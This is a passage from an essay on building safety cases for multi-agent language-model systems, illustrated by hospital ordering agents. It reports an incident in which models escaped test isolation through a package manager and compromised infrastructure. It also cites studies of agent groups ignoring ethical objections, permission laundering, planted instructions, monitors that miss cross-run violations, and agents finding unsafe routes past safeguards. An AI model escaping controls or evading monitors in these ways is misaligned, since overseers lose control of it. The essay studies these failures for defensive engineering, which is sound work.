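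Researchers at York faced a related problem in the 2000s with systems of systems, such as military operations, in which many partly autonomous systems work together. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using Simulation and Machine Learning*, observed that analysts can't easily know in advance which features matter for safety. They simulated a military system of systems and used machine learning to search the results for possible causes of accidents. A hazard that arises between the parts can then appear as a pattern across many runs, even if nobody would have found it by examining each part separately.

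Simulation is in one way easier for AI agents than for aircraft, because the hospital can run its actual agents on invented patients, whereas a simulated aircraft is only a model. The hospital could delay some summaries, shorten others, change the record halfway through an order, and see which combinations lead to harm. But the patients and nurses would still be invented, and the analyst would choose what to vary, so a simulation that never includes a nurse correcting the record at 9:10 won't reveal the out-of-date summary.

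### Where the system stops

All of these methods require the analyst to know what belongs to the system. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, argues that engineers who apply their usual methods to highly capable AI face unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the study of what agents are and how they reason. The usual methods start by drawing the system boundary. Long pictures a large causal diagram with a border around the parts that the designer is responsible for, which are usually the parts the designer controls. A border that is too tight leaves some risks out of the argument, while one that is too wide makes the designer answer for risks that nobody on the project can control.

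An engineer can draw a pump's connections once and rely on the drawing, because the pump won't make new ones. Capable agents have already shown that they can. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. As Autio (2026) recounts in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, the models turned an internal package manager, a service for distributing software, into a message board. They pooled discoveries across runs that were supposed to be independent, and eventually compromised parts of the infrastructure of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Autio asks whether "the agent" in this incident was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole communicating cluster. Each answer gives engineers something different to fix. An analyst who had drawn each run as a separate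 box would have missed the most important connections.

The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty, because drawing its diagram requires knowing what text can reach each model and which actions can have effects outside the system, not a general theory of agents. With four agents and a few fixed tools, an engineer can work out most of this from the software's permissions. The package manager is still a useful warning, because it was ordinary infrastructure that became a channel once agents could both write to it and read from it. The patient record would also be a channel if the ordering agent could add notes to it, since a note about today's order could influence next week's. The diagram therefore needs a line wherever one agent can write something that another can read, whatever that place was designed for.

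The right boundary also depends on who writes the safety case. A company that supplies the agents has no say in how carefully pharmacists check orders. The hospital trains those pharmacists and sets their workload, so it should have evidence for whatever it assumes about them, even if it leaves them outside the boundary.

Long's objection becomes much stronger when agents can run their own code on a networked computer. A list of approved tools is then a poor guide to what the agents can reach, and more capable models will probably find more routes. OpenAI had also intended its test environment to be closed, so the hospital can't rely on its own intention to keep the system closed. It has to show that ordinary software enforces the boundary. Otherwise, its hazard analysis may cover only part of the system it runs.

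Within an enforced boundary, the hospital can begin its argument with losses, as an aircraft maker would, because harm to a patient is the same whether a valve or a language model caused it. But it can't claim that a list of the ways each agent might fail includes every hazard. A more defensible goal would read: "The analysis began with harm to patients and covered every action that can leave the system, and the estimated risk from hazards not yet identified is acceptably low." The claim about unidentified hazards needs separate evidence, because a hazard list can't support it.

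## Arguing from safe components to a safe system

A hospital that buys its four agents from four suppliers might receive four reports, each with good evidence that one agent is safe, and want to conclude that the four agents together are safe. Engineers value this kind of argument because a supplier can do the safety work once for many customers, and a customer can replace one component without rewriting the whole safety case. But the argument depends on knowing exactly what passes between the components, so it is the pattern that using language models as components weakens most.

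### Aircraft functions that share a computer

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot or the flight management system. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, explains that this kept faults from spreading and let engineers argue for each function's safety more or less separately. Integrated modular avionics puts several functions on shared computers, which saves hardware but removes the physical barriers between them. Rushby asked whether engineers could still certify the functions one at a time.

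Rushby concluded that components generally can't be certified separately from the aircraft, and he used Concorde's tyres to explain why. An engineer would list a tyre's interfaces with the rest of the aircraft as the load it carries on the runway and the heat it gives off after the wheels are retracted. The crash of July 2000 showed that a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. A description of how a tyre normally works would not include this hazard, which might not exist on a different aircraft. Rushby therefore settled for a narrower aim, in which engineers would certify each software function for a particular aircraft, using only assumptions about the other functions.

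Regulators did not accept even this much. In *Compositional Certification*, a later set of slides, Rushby knew of no stringent regulatory regime that endorsed building a safety argument up from components. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, with some weak provisions for reusable software. Even in aviation, then, engineers use this pattern cautiously, which matters to anyone borrowing it for another field.

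Carmakers have a version called the "safety element out of context". ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part, such as a brake sensor, without knowing which cars will use it. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, such as the voltage and how quickly the car will react to a fault signal, and the carmaker has to check each assumption against its own design. If the car reacts more slowly than the supplier assumed, the supplier's safety work doesn't cover that car. Similarly, a company that sells a ready-made ordering agent would write down what it assumes about the hospital, and the hospital would have to check those assumptions.

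Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, applied the same idea to the safety argument itself. Each module of the argument must disclose all its evidence and context, because hidden context may be false elsewhere. The first Ariane 5 rocket, for example, was lost in 1996 after its engineers reused software from Ariane 4, which had flown a gentler path. Kelly also argued that a modular safety case can address the behaviour of the whole system, for example with one module for application A, one for application B and a third for the interactions between them.

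### The assume-guarantee rule

A contract states what a component guarantees, provided that stated assumptions about its inputs and surroundings hold. Computer scientists write this as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩. It means that whenever the assumption A is true, the component M makes the guarantee G true. For two components in a row, the rule has three premises:

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩
2. G₁ ⇒ A₂
3. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩

From these it follows that ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ and M₂ together ⟨G₁ and G₂⟩.

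In the hospital, the record agent (M₁) assumes that the patient record is correct and guarantees that its summary lists every recorded allergy. The ordering agent (M₂) assumes that the summary lists every recorded allergy and guarantees that its order conflicts with none of them. The second premise connects the two agents, and it holds trivially here because M₁'s guarantee is identical to M₂'s assumption. If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows logically, without any need to test the agents together.

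Safe components do not guarantee a safe system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents which are safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. Suppose that a ward's agent and a surgical team's agent each order four grams of paracetamol a day, the usual adult maximum, for the same patient. Each agent respects the limit, but the patient is due to receive eight grams. Each agent's guarantee of a safe daily dose depends on the assumption that nobody else is ordering paracetamol. A contract would have exposed the problem by putting that assumption in writing, where somebody could notice that it was false.

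Franco and Gershenson also prove that no method can decide, for every possible agent with unlimited time and memory, whether it will ever run a dangerous program. For agents with finite time and memory, a method exists, but in the worst case it is too slow to be practical. These results rule out a universal safety checker, but an engineer may still be able to establish something useful about one hospital's agents with a few fixed tools.

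The rule needs more care when two components depend on each other. Suppose the record agent guarantees that it will add any missing allergy if the ordering agent asks about it, and the ordering agent guarantees that it will ask if the summary shows that something is missing. If the summary shows no gap, the ordering agent doesn't ask and the allergy stays missing, even though both agents have met their guarantees. Rushby warns that such circular reasoning can be unsound, and he relies on a version by Kenneth McMillan that avoids the problem. Roughly, each guarantee at one moment may depend on the other component's guarantee only at earlier moments, so the reasoning has a starting point.

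Certification also has to cover what happens when components fail. Rushby gives each component a normal guarantee and one or more weaker ones for abnormal conditions. An aircraft's thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it checks that the data is intact and recent, and does something safe if it isn't. Engineers then have to show that the system can't suffer what Rushby calls the domino effect, where one component's drop to a weaker guarantee makes its neighbours drop to weaker ones too, which makes the first component drop further, and so on.

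The hospital could write similar fallbacks. If the record agent can't read the record, it marks the summary as incomplete, and the ordering agent then proposes nothing. This works for failures the software can detect. But if the record agent overlooks an allergy, its summary looks normal, so nothing triggers the fallback and the ordering agent continues as if the normal guarantee held.

### Three conditions, tested on agents

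The first condition is partitioning. In a partitioned system, a faulty component can harm the others only by sending them bad data or by doing its own job badly. It can't overwrite their memory, take their processor time or block their messages. Rushby insists that something outside the components must enforce this, since a failed component can't be relied on to stay within its limits. The hospital can achieve much of this by running each agent in an isolated process with its own memory and credentials. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 shows that isolation can fail, but building better isolation is a familiar engineering problem.

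Partitioning helps less against problems that spread through intended connections. Kelly takes an example from a European railway standard, in which a failed computer "babbles" over a shared data link and disrupts the others. An agent could similarly send long, repetitive messages that push the mention of the allergy out of the receiving agent's limited input.

The list of interfaces must also be complete. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby asks for assurance that engineers have overlooked no interface, including any through the machinery under control, and that shared resources and faults have created no unintended ones. In the hospital, the patient takes the place of the machinery, and two drugs can interact in the body even if the agents that ordered them never exchanged a message.

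The intended interface is a problem too, because it is prose. A contract for an altitude reading can describe everything about it that matters. The contract for the summary covers only the list of allergies, but the rest of the text can also influence the order. A summary might correctly list a penicillin allergy and then add "tolerated amoxicillin last year". Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so the ordering agent might reasonably treat the allergy as doubtful. If that remark came from another patient's notes, the order could be very harmful, even though the record agent met its contract.

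A message can also change what the receiving agent tries to do. Rushby advises that an avionics component should never let another component determine its flow of control, even by making it wait for an acknowledgement that may never come. A language model can't easily follow this advice, because instructions and information reach it in the same stream of text. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that an agent may resist instructions planted in untrusted records and still obey a person who has no authority to change the user's goal. The receiving agent might therefore treat a summary ending in "the consultant wants this started at once" as a command, whoever wrote it.

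The last condition is that the guarantee covers every input that meets the assumption. Engineers can sometimes prove this for a small program, and for a metal part they can test the extremes and rely on smooth behavior in between. Neither method works for an agent, because a harmless rewording of its input can change its output and nobody can test every possible summary.

Writing the assumption precisely enough to check is also hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. On one benchmark, when language models translated plain English into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the meaning. An engineer would probably do better by hand, but would still struggle to formalise the assumption that the ordering agent depends on, which is that "the summary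 includes everything relevant to the choice of drug".

### Guarantees with a probability attached

If an agent's guarantee can't hold for every input, the hospital could at least measure how often it holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of contracts on this idea. It considers a single agent, such as one controlling a care robot, whose plan passes through three layers of protection. The first checks the plan against the user's instructions and policies, the second checks whether the robot is in a situation it is approved for, and the third constrains its movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

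For any number of steps, the probability that every guarantee holds is

P(all hold) = p₁ × p₂|₁ × p₃|₁,₂ × …

Here p₂|₁ is the probability that the second guarantee holds given that the first did, and p₃|₁,₂ is the probability that the third holds given that the first two did. This is the chain rule, which doesn't require the steps to fail independently.

In the robot example, the illustrative figures are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, and their product is 0.857. Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound for engineers who know only each layer's overall success rate. With overall rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.770 of runs must be safe, however the failures overlap. The paper offers a third formula as a tighter lower bound, but it is actually an upper bound because it adds back the chance that two layers fail together. In the paper's example it gives 0.830, while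 the exact calculation gives 0.826, so a safety case that used it would overstate the system's safety.

By the chain rule, if each of the hospital's four agents keeps its guarantee with probability 0.99, given that the earlier ones kept theirs, all four do so with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. With ten agents the figure is about 0.904. At 1,000 orders a day, about 39 orders would involve at least one broken guarantee with four agents, and about 96 with ten. Many of those orders would still be harmless. But if the hospital wanted the contracts alone to keep harmful orders down to one in 10,000, each of the four agents could break its guarantee only about once in 40,000 orders.

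The calculation depends on accurate rates, and a supplier will normally measure its agent on its own test inputs. Suppose that each supplier measured 0.99 on tidy, well-written inputs. In the hospital, one message in five meets the receiving agent's assumption but is long or oddly worded, and the agent keeps its guarantee on only 90% of those messages. Its true rate is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.972. The record agent reads the database directly and stays at 0.99, but the other three all read what another agent wrote. The probability for the whole chain is therefore 0.99 × 0.972³, or about 0.909. About 91 orders a day would have a broken guarantee, compared with the 39 expected from the suppliers' rates.

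The error can also go the other way. Bensalem and colleagues assume that their first layer removes some of the plans the second is more likely to get wrong, so the second does better on the plans it receives (0.94) than it does overall (0.90). They say that only measurement can show whether this happens in a given system.

For a chain of agents, the choice of test inputs can matter far more than whether failures are independent. If the hospital had measured four overall rates of 0.99 in real use, the floor would be 0.96, almost the same as the product. (Independence matters much more when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.)

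To get a valid rate for the ordering agent, the hospital has to collect real summaries from its own record agent, keep the ones that meet the contract, and test the ordering agent on those. The chain rule then applies, but the argument is no longer modular, because the rate depends on both the ordering agent and everything upstream of it, so the supplier can't measure it in advance.

Replacing a component becomes harder for the same reason. In Kelly's example, engineers rewrite an application without changing its contract, and only that application's part of the safety case needs revising. But if the hospital gives the record agent a new model, the agent's summaries will read differently even if they still meet the contract, so the measured rates for the ordering and checking agents will also be out of date.

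Testing each hazard separately doesn't show that the system is safe either. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* compared runs in which agents met a single hazard with runs that combined several. Of the failure modes in the combined runs, 18.9% appeared in none of the corresponding single-hazard runs. A hospital that tested its ordering agent separately on long summaries and on out-of-date ones could miss a failure that occurs only when a summary is both long and out of date.

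Bensalem and colleagues say their formulas are a target for certification and not yet certificates anyone could deploy. Each step in an agent's run depends on the earlier steps, so the standard statistical formulas for independent samples don't apply. Bensalem and colleagues also exclude multi-agent systems, because their contracts check a plan against one human's wishes and don't cover messages from other agents. They suggest adding a layer that would trace every instruction back to a verified person. This would help with the unauthorised "start at once", but a sincere and mistaken summary would still pass.

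### Agents that did well alone and badly together

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on this question. The team, mostly at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to one model working alone and to groups of agents built on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. The team based these on US federal enforcement actions against companies, so each task had a profitable but harmful solution. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide had done through discriminatory loans. The other two were programming tasks, one to recommend news articles, where false stories drew more views, and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

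The groups, built on Claude Opus 4.1, did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which Shen and colleagues measured against Anthropic's published principles for the model. In a sample of 74 proposals, a grader model gave the single agents an average ethics score of 0.85 out of 1 and the groups 0.42. Human raters, who didn't know which was which, gave 0.72 and 0.38. Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received perfect scores, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the difference.

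The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split the work into narrow pieces and left out ethical limits that applied to the whole. An agent that handled the whole proposal always considered discrimination, but an agent working only on financial projections had no reason to. When some agents raised concerns by email, the others ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to those agents. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

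Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the difference in ethics score between groups and single agents.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The newer model almost closed the gap in two settings. In the third, single agents and groups improved by the same amount, so the gap remained. OpenAI's models had no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even alone. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the gap may well be smaller now. For a safety case, though, the unevenness is as much of a problem as the gap, because nobody could have predicted from tests of Opus 4.5 alone which of the three groups would improve more than its members did.

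The experiment is a limited test of contracts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies of this kind don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, and a score of 0.85 is not a guarantee. No one wrote contracts for the narrow pieces of work, either. The managers' instructions left out the ethical limits, so the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule was missing. The obvious repair is to restate those limits in every piece of work. Adding simple reviews didn't close the gap. The experiment does show that testing a model alone isn't enough to conclude that a group built from it will behave equally well.

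*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) sent harmful requests to a single agent, then to an agent that could delegate to a subordinate, and finally to the same pair with tools for the subordinate. It attributes the resulting misalignment to delegation alone, since every agent was aligned individually and none was malicious. In *Worse Together* (2026), each user had a separate agent, and the agents' poor coordination made results worse for the group. This could happen in a hospital if every ward had its own ordering agent and they all drew on the same stock of a scarce drug.

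*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) studies rules that apply across several runs of a system. For instance, a hospital might let an agent send a researcher a list of diagnoses without names on one day and a list of names without diagnoses on another, while forbidding anyone to give the researcher both. Each run is acceptable alone, but together they break the rule. In a case of this type, nine language models judged each action separately and approved nearly all of them. When the same models saw both runs, they flagged the violation. The paper also proves that, for one class of these violations, a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of them. A better model would not remove this limit, because the information it would need is in the other run.

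### What contracts can still cover

Much of a multi-agent system is ordinary software, and contracts for that software work as well as they do in an aircraft. The hospital can require every order to contain a patient number, a drug code, a dose in milligrams and the time when the agent last read the record. It can also give the record agent read-only access to the record. These guarantees hold for every input because ordinary code enforces them. Moving information from prose into fixed fields makes the interface more complete, but the agents lose any information that doesn't fit the fields.

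A correctly formatted action can still be wrong. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel non-refundable bookings. The booking tool accepts any request in the correct format, and the rule against such cancellations exists only in a written policy that the model is supposed to follow. No error appears in the transcript that the operator sees.

Permissions have a similar weakness. *ChainCaps* (2026) uses the term "permission laundering" for a series of calls that are each authorised but together break a policy. If the record agent may read psychiatric notes and the submitting agent may write to an outside pharmacy, the notes could leave the hospital without either agent exceeding its permissions. The paper proposes placing software between the agents and their tools to track authority along the whole chain and prevent it from growing. This software is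 an ordinary component that enforces a contract for the chain, which seems a good use of the pattern.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the share of a system's risk that such contracts cover. Going through some of the ways the hospital's agents could fail gives a rough idea.

| Failure | A contract that would help | What still depends on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| A query times out and the allergy field comes back empty | The field must contain a list, "none recorded" or "not retrieved" | Nothing |
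| A nurse records an allergy after the summary was written | The pharmacy link refuses an order if the record has changed since the agent read it | Nothing |
| The summary omits an allergy | Software copies coded allergies straight from the record to the order | Allergies that appear only in free-text notes |
| The agent renews a strong painkiller for weeks | Every order has an end date and a limit on renewals | Whether the patient needs the drug at all |
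| The agent orders an antibiotic before a blood test | Orders can specify what must happen first | Noticing that the order matters |
| The agent never orders the patient's insulin | None | Everything |
| The agent chooses the wrong drug for the illness | None | Everything |

Contracts for ordinary parts remove two of the seven failures, reduce three and have no effect on the other two. The seven are examples rather than a representative sample, so these counts don't estimate risk, but the hospital could estimate it by sorting the failures from its own trials in the same way. The pattern in the table probably holds more widely. Contracts deal well with missing, late and malformed information, but poorly with clinical judgement, which is the reason for using language models. Contracts can therefore cover a smaller share of the failures in systems whose agents exercise more judgement.

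Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't guarantee a good result. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents carrying out transactions, in which safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review rates most of the evidence in the field as very uncertain.

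For the remaining failures, the hospital needs Kelly's third module, which covers interactions. Its main claim would be about the four agents working together in their current configuration, and its evidence would have to come from trials of the whole chain. The suppliers' reports can still help the hospital choose which agents to try, and may reveal a bad one early, but they can't replace those trials.

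## Arguing from redundancy and independent checks

The hospital already has an agent that stops harmful orders, so a harmful order reaches the pharmacy only if the ordering agent and the checking agent both fail. If each failure is fairly unlikely, both together should be very unlikely. Engineers use this argument from redundancy to claim levels of safety that no single component could reach. The argument assumes that the two safeguards fail for different reasons. Two language models often fail for the same reason, but the hospital can measure how often this happens.

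### Why reactors and aircraft use separate channels

A channel is a set of equipment that can perform a safety function on its own. A reactor might have two cooling pumps so that it stays safe after losing one. But a single flood can stop two pumps of the same make in the same room, and so can a technician who fits the same wrong part to each. This is common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. Nuclear engineers therefore add diversity, which means doing the job by different means, and segregation, which means keeping the channels apart. An ONR guide for inspectors covers redundancy, diversity and segregation together as defences against common-cause failure.

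Aircraft designers face the same problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) mention a crash in which one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They also describe the Airbus A310, which controls its wing slats and flaps with two different programs on two microprocessors. The system continuously compares the two outputs and disconnects itself if they differ too much, because the crew can land safely without it. Swedish State Railways used a similar design for signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between two programs turned the lights red.

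Each system only has to detect a disagreement between its programs and fall back on something safe, without working out which program is right. The hospital could do the same by holding an order for a pharmacist whenever its agents disagree. This won't help when both agents make the same mistake, because then they agree.

### The beta factor

Rausand's lecture slides on risk assessment, *Common Cause Failures*, divide a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why one item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why others failed too. If damp air ruins several gas detectors in the same room, the damp is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. Analysts find coupling factors by looking for what the items have in common, such as design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

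The simplest way to put a number on the problem is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ (1 − β)²p² + βp

The first term is the probability that two separate failures coincide, and the second is the probability that one cause disables both channels. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.000081 and 0.001, so the total is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if the channels were independent. This modest amount of sharing makes joint failure about eleven times as likely, and the second term accounts for nearly all of the probability.

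Adding a third channel of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. The chance that all three fail is still about 0.0010. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) points out that no amount of redundancy can reduce the risk below this level. He estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures.

Engineers have several ways to choose β for a particular plant. One is a checklist in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, with about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as separation, diversity and training. According to Rausand, the checklist gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the decision logic, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves.

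The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses records of actual failures to estimate how often components fail from a shared cause, and updates its estimates every five years. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that for one class of motor-driven pump, a second pump failed for the same reason in about 1% of failure events. Among failures with an environmental cause, the share was about 3.5%. The records are becoming too sparse to support such estimates because common-cause failures have become rare. The database has 164 of them for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020.

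The beta-factor model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, when in practice it might disable only two out of three. It also keeps each channel's total failure rate fixed, so when an engineer eliminates a shared cause and lowers β, the modelled rate of independent failures rises. But using the model requires the writer of a safety case to state what fraction of a channel's failures come from shared causes, and claiming independence amounts to setting that fraction, β, to zero.

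### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software makes the problem harder, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. N-version programming is meant to address this. Several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method depends on different teams making different mistakes, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

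Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million simulated inputs and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

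Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million tests. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed neither mistake on the specification. Common teaching at one university doesn't explain the pattern either, because each common fault in their preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Some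 parts of a problem may be hard enough that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's finding that failures were not independent. They objected that the program was small, that the testing was inadequate, and that "classroom programmers" had followed no rigorous process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the study their critics cited against them had tested independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test independence and also found that failures were not independent.

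Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger argument, although their experiment tested mostly inexperienced programmers on one small problem. The experiment is good evidence that independence can't be assumed, but much weaker evidence of how far other software departs from it.

Redundancy did help in their experiment. A single program failed on average in 0.0007 of the tests, while three programs voting failed in 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the voting system would have failed in only about 0.000001. This difference matters most when safety requirements are extremely strict. American regulators want critical failures in airliners to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means at most one in a billion hours. Two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would meet that target if they failed independently, but would miss it by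 a factor of 100 if they shared just 1% of their failures.

Engineers still lack the operating data to estimate common-cause failure in software. Partly for that reason, *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) proposed an adapted beta-factor method for digital control systems in nuclear plants. The problem has also become more pressing. Cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, but language models have made it cheap enough for people to try again (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). A hospital that asks a second agent to check the first is relying on much the same idea.

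### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

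Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying the two best models from two suppliers may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily more varied.

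These percentages are not beta factors, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. For a checker, the relevant calculation is

P(B repeats A's error | A errs) = P(B errs | A errs) × P(same error | both err)

and Kim and colleagues' 60% is an average for the last term only. If the second model errs on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, it repeats the first model's mistake on about 30% of them.

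*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what the hospital needs, because it counts every case in which at least one model is wrong. On a set of difficult science questions, four pairs of models gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of those cases. Encouragingly, some pairs evidently have quite different weaknesses, but this range also makes an average over many models a poor guide to the two that a hospital uses.

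Larger groups don't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best model alone. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models an equal vote, but shared errors must matter a great deal, because if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

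At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the group collectively "knows" the law. That reading is generous, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about as often.

The problem extends beyond multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. This correlation probably overstates how much the models share faults, because two forecasters who sensibly give an event a 70% chance will have the same error if it doesn't happen, even though neither necessarily made a mistake. By contrast, a doctor can usually identify what was wrong with a harmful prescription.

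In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, the one most relevant to the hospital, one model judged the answers of others. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. As a result, judges consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. A weak checking agent in the hospital would therefore miss errors and also delay correct orders.

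### When agents read each other's answers

In a simple vote, each model at least answers separately, but agents in a debate read each other's answers and then revise their own, in the hope of settling on the best argument. This gives errors another way to spread, a problem Reid and colleagues call conformity bias.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) counted how often agents in a debate abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one. They did so most often when no other agent had initially agreed with them, and less often the more initial supporters they had. This is bad for redundancy, because the safety argument depends most on a lone agent that has noticed a problem. The size of the effect varied a lot. On a set of school mathematics problems, the GPT and Mistral models in the study were far less likely to give way than the LLaMA model.

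An agent's answer can also depend on who it is told the other agents are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents went along with wrong answers more often when these came from members of their own group than when they came from another group. The hospital would naturally describe its four agents as a team in their instructions, which might make the checking agent less useful.

Models sometimes change their answers when asked to think again, so a changed answer isn't always a sign of conformity. To separate the two effects, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares agents that saw their peers' answers with agents that reconsidered alone. It also cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that a majority vote taken before any discussion accounts for much of the benefit credited to debate. If so, discussion adds little accuracy and destroys the independence that a safety case would want to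 claim. Discussion isn't always harmful, though, as *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites a finding that a single correct dissenter can sharply reduce an agent's tendency to yield to a wrong majority.

The hospital can keep most of the benefit by having the checking agent record a verdict before it sees the ordering agent's reasons. If the two agents then discuss the order, the software should keep the original verdict, so that the order still goes to a pharmacist even if the checking agent withdraws its objection.

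### What the checking agent is worth

Suppose one in 100 orders proposed by the ordering agent is harmful, and the checking agent misses one in 20 of the harmful orders it sees. If the failures are independent, 0.01 × 0.05 of all proposed orders, or one in 2,000, are harmful and get through. At 1,000 orders a day, that is one harmful order every two days on average.

Now suppose that the checking agent shares the ordering agent's blind spot in 40% of the harmful cases. It misses all of those, and one in 20 of the rest:

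0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43

The pair then lets through harmful orders at a rate of 0.01 × 0.43 of all orders, about one in 230, or more than four a day. The checking agent still stops over half of the harmful orders, so it is worth having. But a safety case that assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of almost nine.

Making the checking agent more careful would hardly change this. Even if it caught every harmful order outside the shared blind spot, one order in 250 would still be harmful. Adding a second checking agent with the same blind spot would also leave the rate at about one in 250, although a calculation that assumed independence would give one in 40,000. Halving the blind spot to 20% would help much more, reducing the rate to about one in 420. Using a value from industrial hardware would be risky too. A shared fraction of 10%, at the top of the IEC 61508 range,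 would give one in 690, which understates the rate here by a factor of about three.

To shrink the blind spot, the hospital has to find out what the two agents have in common. Rausand's search for similarities works well for this.

| What the agents share | How both could fail | How to weaken the link |
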